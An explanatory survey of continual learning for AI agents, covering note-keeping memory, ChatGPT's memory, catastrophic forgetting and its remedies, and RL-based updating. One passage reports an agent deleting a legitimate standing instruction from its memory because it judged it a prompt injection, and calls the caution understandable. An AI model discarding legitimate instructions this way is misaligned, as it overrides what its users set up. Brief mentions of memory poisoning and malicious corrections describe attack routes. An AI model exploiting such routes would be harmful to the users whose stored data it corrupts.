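In one experiment, GPT-5.4 went repeatedly through 19 puzzles that it had solved every time without notes, revising its notes after each puzzle with the correct solution in front of it. By the end it solved only about 54% of them. When it wrote its notes from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. So the solutions contained what the model needed, but revising the notes after each puzzle made them worse.

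The drop from 100% probably overstates the usual damage, since the team chose the 19 puzzles because the model had solved them. They then ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without notes, though not on every attempt. It solved an average of 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass through the stream and 38.5% after ten passes. A loss of 20 points seems a fairer estimate than one of 46, but it is still large given that the agent had been studying the answers.

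Newer models still had the problem when they managed their own notes. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them a coding agent's tools and let them freely inspect, revise and delete their notes as they worked through 400 steps of the puzzle stream.

| Model | Accuracy without notes (%) | Peak (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
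| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues write that every model fell to or below its level without notes, but by their own figures Sonnet 5 finished eight points above that level. They also tested seven published memory systems with two models in three environments. Each system fell from its peak in at least one of these combinations, but that is a weak test of a general law.

The team traced the decline to three causes. The first is that the model grouped experiences that did not belong together. On its own, the model sorted the puzzles into their six types only after 568 examples. When it had to write lessons at every step, it often merged puzzles of different types before it had learned to tell them apart.

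The second problem is overgeneralising. Each revision tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In the housework simulation, some tasks required the agent to pick up an object and put it somewhere, while others required it to clean the object first, and lessons from one kind of task misled the agent on the other. The office assistant's discount note would be the same kind of error.

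The third cause is overfitting, in which a run of similar tasks produces notes that are too specific. After repeated practice on one family of puzzles, the model still solved those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations.

A further experiment compared ways of updating the notes on the same stream of puzzles. GPT-5.4 ended at 43.2% when it could rewrite existing entries, 50.0% when it could only add entries, and 64.0% when it could add and delete but not edit. It reached 70.0% when it could only add entries and could not see the earlier ones while writing, so early mistakes had evidently been shaping later entries. Keeping the raw records of past puzzles, with no lessons, gave the highest result, 76.6%.

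Raw records did well elsewhere too. On the housework tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 90% with all the records in its context, and between 58% and 85% with lessons. One exception was AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, where Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with the playbook method ACE and 70% with the best selection of records. Overall, these results largely agree with Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, where GPT-5.4 gained more from its plain history than from a notepad or from ACE.

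But in the tests that compared raw records with lessons, all the stored material went into the context. A year of office work would not fit, so an agent that keeps raw records would have to search them and could again miss a relevant note. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to generalise. They recommend keeping the original records as evidence and writing lessons selectively, instead of after every task.

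### Learning from corrections

Tablan and colleagues got much better results from notes. They tested agents on 97 customer service tasks for a simulated bank with about 700 policy documents. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by another model, looks up the relevant policies and changes records in a database. It passes if the final database is correct. The baseline agent could search all the policy documents but kept nothing from one conversation to the next. The learning agents could also search a store of their own rules, which started empty.

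Each agent attempted every task four times. After each conversation, one group of agents learned only whether they had succeeded. Another group also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent then wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

Mistral Large, an open-weight model, passed 6.4% of its attempts without a memory, 10.3% when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it received corrections. With corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved in four attempts without a memory. Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

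However, the agents were repeating the same tasks, and the correction after a failure contained the answer. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer words things differently each time, so an agent still has to recognise the situation. This defence is reasonable for a bank that gets the same requests every week. But nothing in the results suggests that a rule from one task helped with another. When the agents first attempted the later tasks, they already had stored rules from most of the earlier ones, yet they did no better than agents without a memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule.

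The study also has practical limits. Each condition ran once, the feedback was always correct, and the team had built the memory system it was testing. Even with corrections, Mistral Large failed 35% of the time on a task it had passed on the previous attempt.

The rules in this system differed from the notes that deteriorated in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The agent wrote one narrow rule per conversation, a program checked that important values were copied exactly, and later entries could not weaken a rule that came from a verified correction. The agent also looked up rules when it needed them instead of reading them all. These restrictions may explain why the notes remained useful, although four rounds gave them little time to deteriorate. Together, the two studies suggest that written memory works well for specific corrections to recurring tasks, and much less well when a model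 keeps trying to improve its own generalisations.

### ChatGPT's memory

The largest memory system in public use relies on this kind of rewriting. On 4 June 2026 (Thurrott, 2026), OpenAI began rolling out the latest version of dreaming, ChatGPT's background memory process. The older saved notes could contradict one another, but OpenAI concedes that the first version, from 2025, was never good enough to work without them.

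OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's memory carries facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current as time passes. In one example, a user asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure under water. ChatGPT replies with a general shopping list when it has no memory, but with memory it recalls the user's camera, housing and flash units and names a trigger that fits them.

AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* (2026) reports that recall of facts rose from 41.5% with the saved notes of 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new version. Accuracy on questions whose answer depends on how much time has passed rose from 9.4% in the original to 75.1%. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five, which made it affordable to offer.

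These improvements are large, and they came in the area that seems hardest for memory systems. Genies tested systems on Memora, its benchmark that follows users over weeks and months, and found that recall was among the easier tasks. The systems had more trouble keeping up with changes in users' preferences and plans.

OpenAI's tests measure whether ChatGPT knows its user, which is a smaller goal than learning to do a job. They also compare three versions of the product, so they don't show whether one user's memory gets better or worse after a thousand updates. OpenAI has not explained whether dreaming revises its previous summary or starts again from the original chats. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this choice could matter a great deal.

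### The case for learning in text

Letta, a company that makes software for agents with memory, argued in *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) that agents should do most of their learning in text. Notes are easy to read and delete, and backing them up takes little storage, whereas storing a full copy of a large model's weights after every lesson would be impractical. Notes also still work when a better model comes out, while lessons trained into the old model's weights do not transfer.

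Letta also asks whose experience a shared model should learn from. If a provider with millions of users trains one model on everyone's conversations, the model may reveal one user's private data to another. If it trains a separate model for each user, it has to test and maintain millions of models.

Tablan and colleagues provide some evidence that one model's notes can help another. When Mistral Large read the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, well above the 17.0% it reached by learning for itself. The weaker model's rules also raised Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 31.4%. However, they cite another study in which a model scored lower with a different model's notes than with none. False notes are also hard to delete once other notes have drawn on them, and attackers can write to a memory store too.

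Letta has since become more critical of the notes that models write. In *Memory Models: Towards Agents That Learn* (2026), it reports that some memories become generic and lose detail after repeated refinement, much as Zhang and colleagues found, while others are too specific to be useful. Letta blames training that rewards models for finishing the current task but not for leaving behind something useful for the next one. It wants to train memory models whose reward depends on how well an agent later performs with the notes they wrote. It expects agents to eventually train some of these notes into their weights, mainly to reduce the need for long contexts.

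Letta's July 2026 benchmark, described in *Evaluating Memory in Production Agents*, includes an office manager whose memory already contains three dated corrections about ordering supplies. When a fourth complaint arrived, Claude Fable 5 worked out a general rule, while GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth dated correction. In another case, Claude Sonnet 5 found a strange but legitimate standing instruction in its memory, decided that it looked like a prompt injection and deleted it. The caution is understandable, since an agent often cannot tell who put the notes in its memory.

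### Can text support open-ended discovery?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a longer context would not be enough for continual learning. He was partly answering Amodei, whom he understood to be suggesting that it might be. Byrnes distinguished keeping track of information from building new knowledge, and argued that no system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

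Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books do not answer, or take the subject further. A sentence about eigenvectors makes sense only to someone who already understands matrices. The model's weights do not change as it reads, so for each new token it has to make sense of the textbook from scratch in one pass through its layers. A student would also start out baffled, but her brain changes as she studies, and after some weeks the same sentence is easy.

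One reader replied that the model can get around this by writing. Within a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a model with 60 layers can take at most 60 steps that build on one another. Each token it produces is fed back in at the first layer, so a thousand tokens of written reasoning allow up to 60,000 such steps. If the model works out what a matrix is and writes a good explanation, the stored keys and values for that explanation could do the same job as changed weights when it goes on to eigenvectors.

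Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's own would just be more of the same. Writing also limits how much information the model can pass on, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while each layer passes thousands of numbers to the next. His critic accepted that current models are bad at this kind of learning but thought training could teach them to write explanations suited to their own lower layers.

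Some evidence counts against the strongest form of Byrnes's claim. Letta reports that models trained only on text from before 1930 can learn from their context to program in Python, which dates from 1991. This is close to Byrnes's experiment, but Letta gives no scores, and imitating a few short programs would be far easier than extending a branch of mathematics. The rules that agents learned in Li and colleagues' text games are weaker evidence, because the agents did not have to build one new idea on another.

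Zhang and colleagues' results are closer to what Byrnes would expect, since their agents built notes upon notes and the notes got worse. But the agents did well with the raw records, so the problem was how they wrote lessons, and Letta's proposed training might improve that. If a model with fixed weights solved a very hard problem using ideas it already had, that would not refute Byrnes, because he thinks models are very good at using ideas from their training.

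His argument seems to explain well why notes are an inefficient way to learn a whole new field, but it seems weaker as proof that notes could never be enough. Most jobs do not require anyone to invent a field. The office assistant already understands invoices and discounts and only has to learn which client wants what, and notes can record that.

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. It would require training a large model from scratch on filtered text, then making two copies. One copy would have the textbooks in its context, and the other would be trained further on them. If the second copy alone could go beyond the books, changing the weights would have provided something that the context could not.

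## Why does training on new material damage old abilities?

In Byrnes's proposed experiment, only the copy that trained on the textbooks would risk losing old abilities. Training on linear algebra would change the same weights that store its French and its accountancy. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in neural networks in 1989. *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, a 2013 review, attributes it to the way networks store information, with each item spread over many weights and each weight shared by many items.

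### When two gradients conflict

A training step on new material changes the weights by −η∇L_new, where η is the step size. For a small step, this changes the loss on an old task by about

change in old loss ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the step helps both tasks, but if it is negative, the gradients conflict and the old loss rises. Ordinary training never computes ∇L_old, so it does nothing to avoid steps that damage the old task.

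Suppose a network has a single weight, w. Its old task has loss ½(w−1)², which is zero at w = 1, and its new task has loss ½(w−3)². The network has already learned the old task, so it starts at w = 1. The gradient of the new loss there is 1 − 3 = −2, so training raises w. Between w = 1 and w = 3, the two gradients have opposite signs, so each step that lowers the new loss raises the old one. Training stops at w = 3, where the new loss is 0 and the old loss is ½(3−1)² = 2.

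To limit the damage, we can add a penalty of ½(w−1)² for moving away from the old value. Training now stops where (w−3) + (w−1) = 0, at w = 2, and both losses are 0.5. Tripling the penalty moves the end point to w = 1.5, which lowers the old loss to 0.125 but raises the new one to 1.125. No value of w brings the sum of the two losses below 1.

With two weights, the tasks need not interfere. Suppose the old loss is ½(w₁−1)² and the new one is ½(w₂−3)². If training on the new task starts from (1, 0), it changes only w₂ and ends at (1, 3), where both losses are zero.

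Real tasks probably share some weights and not others. If the new loss is instead ½(w₁+w₂−3)², the new task uses both weights, while the old task still uses only w₁. From (1, 0), training raises both weights equally and ends at (2, 1), where the new loss is zero but the old loss has risen to 0.5. This damage was avoidable, because both losses are zero at (1, 2). A network with billions of weights may have many such solutions, and most remedies for forgetting steer training towards them.

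Test scores can also exaggerate how much a network has lost. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Zheng and colleagues on "spurious forgetting", in which a model keeps the underlying knowledge but stops applying it properly to the task. Freezing the lowest layers during training largely prevented this.

### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Training on both losses at once would take the two-weight network to (1, 2). The office assistant could train each night on the day's logs plus a sample of its old letters in French.

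In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) analysed replay using a simple mathematical model that produces old behaviour with probability β and new behaviour with probability 1 − β. If the two behaviours do not overlap and the training data contains only the new one, the loss is log(1/(1−β)) plus a term that does not depend on β. The loss is lowest at β = 0, so training eliminates the old behaviour even if the model had learned it perfectly. If replay makes old examples a fraction λ of the data, the loss is lowest at β = λ.

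This model leaves out prompts. A real assistant can tell from a request whether to write in French, so 10% replay would not limit it to French one time in ten. But the result helps explain why a little replay can prevent much of the damage. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters on new text. Mixing in a small share of the original text and adjusting the learning rate kept the damage close to negligible.

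Replay also did well in a small standard test in which a network learns the ten handwritten digits two at a time. *Context Channel Capacity* (Cheng, 2026) reports that plain training ended with 18.7% accuracy over all ten digits, about what a network would score if it knew only the last pair. With replay, accuracy was 85.9%.

The main cost of rehearsing old material is computing time. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) note in *Forget Forgetting* that storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month, while renting a machine with eight A100 graphics processors can cost over $30 an hour. The more an agent has learned, the more it has to rehearse. A company that adapts someone else's model may also lack access to the original training data, and privacy rules may require it to delete its own logs.

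### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, needs no old data once it has measured which weights matter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) and compared it to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value. As *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) sets it out, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

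L_B is the loss on the new task, θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the springs. Fᵢ, the Fisher information for weight i, sets the stiffness of that weight's spring. To estimate Fᵢ, the training program calculates how sensitive the log-probability of the answer is to weight i on examples from the old task, squares each result and averages them.

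In the last two-weight example, the old task does not use w₂, so F₂ = 0 and EWC lets that weight move freely. It reaches (1, 2), where both losses are zero. Penalizing changes to both weights equally would lead to about (1.67, 0.67), with a loss of 0.22 on each task. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that on real image tasks, weighting the penalty by importance also worked significantly better than treating all weights alike.

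EWC stores an old value and an importance for every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. According to *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), computing the Fisher values exactly also takes longer the more possible outputs a network has. A language model has one for every token in its vocabulary.

EWC can also fail completely. In Cheng's test with digits, it scored 18.9%, almost the same as plain training. It tends to do badly when the network has no information about which task an input belongs to. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) identifies another weakness. The Fisher value for a correct answer depends on (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives that answer. All else equal, an answer at p = 0.99 contributes 1,600 times less than one at p = 0.6. EWC can therefore give the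 weakest protection to what the network has learned best.

### Adding new weights

Adapters leave all the original weights unchanged. LoRA, the most common kind, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W. The layer then uses W + BA, and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter with an inner dimension of 16 adds 131,072 weights, less than 1% of that number.

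A model with an adapter can still forget, because the attached adapter changes the layer's output for every input. An adapter trained on invoices also affects how the model handles letters in French. The company could train a separate adapter for each kind of work, but the scaffold would then have to choose the right one each time, and lessons from one job would not help with another. Small adapters can also store only a limited amount. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Biderman and colleagues in which LoRA forgot less than full training but also learned less.

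Lin and colleagues proposed changing only a few weights at a time. They replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a trainable key and value. For each token, the model looks up the slots whose keys match best, 32 for each of four heads, and adds their values to its computation. Training can then store a new fact in a few slots while the rest of the network stays frozen.

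Training every slot that the model looks up still causes forgetting, since some of those slots help with grammar or other general skills. Lin and colleagues therefore ranked the slots with a formula from document search:

score of slot i = (share of this batch's lookups that go to slot i) × log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores log(1) = 0, however often the new fact uses it. Training updates only the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the main test.

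In that test, the models learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each in many paraphrases. Lin and colleagues then tested the models on a separate set of questions, NaturalQuestions. Scores fell by 89% after full training, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning. The models trained with sparse memory finetuning also learned at least as many of the new facts as the others. When the models were trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages instead, full training and LoRA worked much better for learning the new material than they had in the trivia test, but they still caused more forgetting than sparse memory finetuning.

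Part of the difference comes from the training algorithm. The sparse method used a simpler algorithm, which had not helped the other two methods in the same way. When all three used the same algorithm, the sparse method still forgot less, but by a smaller margin. The model was also small and had its memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to models that had already finished training and again found rapid learning with little forgetting, while full training severely damaged mathematical reasoning. Both papers mostly tested facts, and a skill such as writing tactful letters may not fit into a few hundred memory slots.

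### Training on the model's own outputs

How much a model forgets also depends on who wrote the text it trains on. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose the company wants purchase order numbers in subject lines. If the assistant trains on the bookkeeper's emails, it also picks up her greetings and abbreviations. If it writes eight drafts and gets a reward for those with the number, it can learn the rule and otherwise write as before.

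Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter language model learning mathematics, science questions and tool use, and on a robot control model. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare ones that were equally good at the new task. Reinforcement learning left earlier abilities nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but damaged earlier abilities much more, especially when the model was learning mathematics.

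They explained the difference by how far training moves a model's answers, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability after training. The divergence is zero if these probabilities have not changed. The divergence on prompts from the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network.

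The researchers also tested this explanation on the image network, which had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 8 was a correct label for a picture of a 4. Supervised training on arbitrary correct labels caused a lot of forgetting. When the researchers instead chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting because it settles on solutions close to what the model already does.

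In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models. They traced this to training on the model's own outputs, not to the extra penalty that many training programs add to keep a model close to its starting point.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but offices often have only examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher has a worked example in its context. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to feedback. When a model learned coding,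 this method, SDPO, balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

SDPO did much worse over a longer training sequence. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO at first learned mathematics better than GRPO, scoring 56.42% against 44.67%, but by the end its scores had dropped to 34.38% in mathematics and 9.93% in tool use. When SDPO kept updating the teacher, scores fell to near zero after the third stage. GRPO ended above the original model in every category.

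In SDPO, the teacher provides a target for every token, so the student copies the teacher's formatting habits and errors along with its useful corrections. If the teacher is then updated from the student, the errors can build up. Damage was worst on tasks moderately similar to the training material. After training on mathematics, for example, the model got worse at a set of hard science questions. Such tasks seem to share enough with the training material for the updates to affect them, but not enough to benefit.

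Training with GRPO also causes forgetting when the tasks are less familiar. In *RL Forgets!*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had used tasks the models had already partly learned in their original training. They trained a model that handles images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts.

| Training method | Average just after learning each task (%) | Average after all five tasks (%) |
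|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.77 | 40.30 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 |

GSPO is a newer form of reinforcement learning, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' own method. Supervised fine-tuning lost the most, about 22 points, which is consistent with the finding in *RL's Razor* that it causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. But GRPO lost 11 points and GSPO 14, so these results, unlike that paper's, suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem.

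Luo and colleagues also dispute the use of KL divergence on new-task prompts. They prove a limit on forgetting that depends on how much the model's answers change on old tasks, and they argue that changes on the new task can substitute for this measure only when the tasks are similar. For example, an assistant's answers about invoices could change a lot while its French stayed the same, or the reverse. Across models of different sizes, a KL penalty on the new task made learning worse without reliably reducing forgetting.

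CPO is closer to EWC. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises later changes to them, without computing Fisher values. Protecting the same number of weights at random raised the final average only from 55.93% to 56.15%, so the choice of weights matters a great deal. CPO protects no weights during the first task, yet the model's average on general tests rose from 59.50% before the sequence to 64.30% after it. These results are good, but the method's designers obtained them on a benchmark they built themselves, with models of at most 8 billion parameters.

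### Damage that no method can avoid

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, asks when forgetting is avoidable at all. If a network's features are frozen and only a final layer trains on them, with squared error as the loss, the forgetting of old task A is exactly

½ Δᵀ Σ_A Δ

Δ is the change in the weights since the network learned A, and Σ_A records which combinations of features A uses. In the one-weight example, Σ_A is 1 and Δ is 2, which gives the old loss of 2. In the partly shared example, only w₁ counts and it moved by 1, which gives a loss of 0.5. An update that changes the weights only in directions A does not use causes no forgetting.

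If two tasks use the same direction and need different values along it, some loss is unavoidable. Störk varied the overlap between pairs of conflicting tasks. With no overlap, learning the second task did not damage the first. With full overlap, plain training caused a loss of 2.0, and even the best compromise had a total loss of 1.0, as in the one-weight example. In another experiment, plain training raised the old task's loss by 13.94, and protecting the old task completely left the new one with a loss of 13.94.

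The exact formula applies to a network with frozen features, but a language model's features change when all its weights are trained. For deep networks, Störk replaces Σ_A with the curvature of the old loss, averaged along the straight line between the weights before and after training on the new task. This works for a general network but requires measuring the old loss at several points along that line, so the old task alone is not enough to predict the damage.

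Tasks conflict in this sense only if the input does not show which one applies. One client may want the purchase order number in the subject line and another may want it left out, but each email names the client, so one set of weights can follow both rules. If the first client changes its mind in June, the right answer to the same request changes, and no single set of weights can give both answers unless the date is in the context.

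A network can also run out of capacity. Störk's method for protecting old tasks worked until the tasks had used up all the available directions, which happens after twelve tasks if there are 24 features and each task uses two directions. Cheng proves more generally that a network with a fixed number of weights cannot retain an unlimited number of unrelated tasks if it sees each task only once. This limit does not explain why EWC failed on the digits, because Cheng trained another network of comparable size that retained all five pairs with 98.8% accuracy. That network generated different weights for each task, but it had learned to do this by training on all the tasks together. Nobody knows how close large language models are to their limits.

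### When forgetting helps

When the client changes a rule, the assistant should forget the old one. In the one-weight example, stopping at w = 2 makes sense only if the old task will come back. If it never does, the compromise adds 0.5 to the loss on every new case and has no benefit.

In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on continual learning wrongly assumes that a learner should retain everything. Retaining everything makes sense if future tasks will resemble past ones. They compared a learner that trains on all tasks so far with one that resets its weights at the start of each task and trains only on that task. Both made the same number of updates, and they scored each learner by its average performance on the current task throughout training.

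| Tasks | Retain everything | Reset for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of the same ten classes from 2004 to 2014 | 0.681 | 0.465 |
| Five unrelated image datasets | 0.430 | 0.470 |
| Ten robot manipulation tasks | 0.274 | 0.514 |

Retention helped a lot when the world changed gradually. It slightly hurt performance on the unrelated images and hurt it much more on the robot tasks, although results on the robot tasks varied widely between runs.

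A learner that resets makes many mistakes at first, while one that retains everything may keep making a few because of outdated habits. When those habits do lasting harm, there is a task length beyond which resetting is better:

break-even length = (extra early errors from resetting) / (extra errors per step from old habits)

Suppose that resetting the office assistant causes 60 extra mistakes while it relearns the job, and that keeping its old habits would cause two mistakes a day. Resetting then leads to fewer mistakes overall if the new conditions last longer than 30 days. If the old habits cause no lasting harm, resetting never makes up for the extra mistakes, however long the new conditions last. On the photos, retention still did better than resetting after four times as much training per task, but its lead had shrunk from 0.216 to 0.10.

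These experiments compare two extremes. Nobody would reset a language model to random weights, and the nearest practical equivalent would be returning to the released checkpoint. Lanzillotta and colleagues propose learners that predict which past experience will be useful, and show that training on a window of recent tasks can beat both extremes when conditions drift. They limit their argument to performance on current tasks. But an assistant should remember a rule against sending out contracts even if the rule has not come up for a year, and a model must also keep its safety training.

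### Loss of plasticity

A network can also have the opposite problem and lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of image and reinforcement learning tasks. With standard methods, the networks got worse at learning new tasks until they did no better than a shallow network, which has hardly any layers for learning features.

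One known cause is units that stop responding. Many networks contain units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. If training pushes z below zero for every input, the unit's output and the gradient for its weights are always 0. Training on those inputs can no longer change the unit, so the network loses part of its capacity to learn.

Replay can make learning harder for a different reason. After three years of nightly training, one day's logs would be about a thousandth of the assistant's stored experience. If it replayed everything in proportion, tonight's training data would be almost identical to last night's, and the weights would barely move. Cho and colleagues saw this effect in networks learning 100 classes of images in ten stages. When they replayed more old data, the networks forgot less but did worse on new classes. Resetting the weights before each stage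 restored the networks' ability to learn.

A full reset requires retraining on all the old data, so Cho and colleagues reset only the weights that contribute least to the current task, returning them to their values from before the sequence. They also keep a running average of the weights to stabilize training. In tests on image classifiers and language models, this matched or beat more elaborate methods with a quarter to a third of the computation. The method still requires the old data, so a company that wants its assistant to keep learning this way has to keep the logs.

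## Does changing the weights of a deployed agent work better than keeping notes?

Even if nightly training left the office assistant's French intact, the company would still have to decide what to train it on. Suppose a client finally pays an overdue invoice after the assistant has sent eleven reminders, looked up two contracts and offered a small discount. The log records every step but doesn't show which one got the invoice paid, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. The discount may have persuaded the client, or the client's bookkeeper may have come back from holiday.

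Training the assistant to reproduce everything in its log would reinforce its mistakes along with its good work. Distinguishing the two requires feedback, which is scarce in an office. Software can be checked with tests, but there is no equivalent for an email. People rarely praise a good email and may take days to correct a bad one. A client who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

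Some methods need no outside feedback. Hou and colleagues describe TTRL, which bases rewards on the model's own answers to problems that come without solutions. If 12 of 16 attempts to add up a bill give the same total, the training program rewards those 12. This can work when the most common answer is usually right, but it would also reinforce any mistake the model usually makes.

The logs also contain contracts and salaries, which a model trained on them and shared between customers could leak. The provider has to remove the private material, keep separate weights for each customer, or leave most of the logs unused.

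### How attempts become updates

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, gets its signal by comparing several attempts at the same task:

1. The model attempts the task G times, and chance makes the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each reward to get the attempt's advantage, Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G.
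4. It changes the weights so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in an attempt with a negative one becomes less probable. Most versions also limit how far one update can move these probabilities.

Suppose the assistant drafts the same invoice four times and only one draft has the purchase order number. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting the average from each reward gives the correct draft an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25 each. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of its difficulty, so high rewards on an easy task don't look like an improvement.

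This is a crude way to assign credit. Every token in the correct draft gets the same advantage, including those in a clumsy greeting. If all four drafts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even if the accounting software returned an error message that gave the exact cause.

SDPO, the form of self-distillation that forgot badly over a long training sequence, was designed to use such messages. The model first answers a request x with a text y. Then the training program adds the feedback f to the context of a copy of the model, which serves as the teacher. The teacher does not write a new answer. It computes how probable each token of the old answer is now that the feedback is in its context, and the advantage of token yₜ is

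Aₜ = log[π(yₜ | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* gives an example in which a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model writes one that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's token probabilities were close to the student's for most of the answer, but differed where the code extended the range to n + 1. If the student gave a token there a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the token's advantage would be log(0.05/0.8), about −2.8, and the update would mainly affect the mistake.

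On programming problems with error messages, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO needed only a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final accuracy. On science questions and tool use, where the only outside feedback was a score, the training program showed the teacher a successful attempt at the same question, and SDPO still led by 70.2% to 66.6%. SDPO can also start learning before the first success. On programming problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of including a correct one, training on a single problem's error messages found solutions in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

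The method depends on how well the model uses feedback in its context, and larger models gained more. One advantage in an office is that it can learn from the bookkeeper's corrections, which come as sentences rather than scores. But the teacher cannot independently check a correction, so a mistaken or malicious one would train the model just as directly as a correct one.

### Models that change while they read

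In test-time training, the model keeps learning to predict the next token, as it did before release, using whatever text it is reading. This requires no attempts or corrections.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, used this to replace part of the context window. Their model can look back directly over only the last 8,000 tokens. Everything earlier has to survive in its weights, which take one training step after every 1,000 tokens:

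Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient of the loss over the latest 1,000 tokens)

The steps change only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network. A second layer next to each of these stays frozen to protect what the model learned in its original training.

A model trained in the usual way gains little from updating its weights as it reads. In a small experiment, such a model did only slightly better than one with no memory. The researchers therefore trained the starting weights, W₀, to give a low loss after the updates, which requires calculating how a small change in W₀ would affect every later step. With these starting weights, the small model predicted text almost as well as one that could look back over all the earlier text.

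The main test used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens. With 128,000 tokens of context, the updating model predicted text better than a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast. But average prediction error mostly reflects how well a model follows the general sense of a text. Tandon and colleagues compare their method to a student who keeps the intuition from a lecture but forgets the lecturer's first word, which suggests that an agent using it may lose exact details such as a purchase order number.

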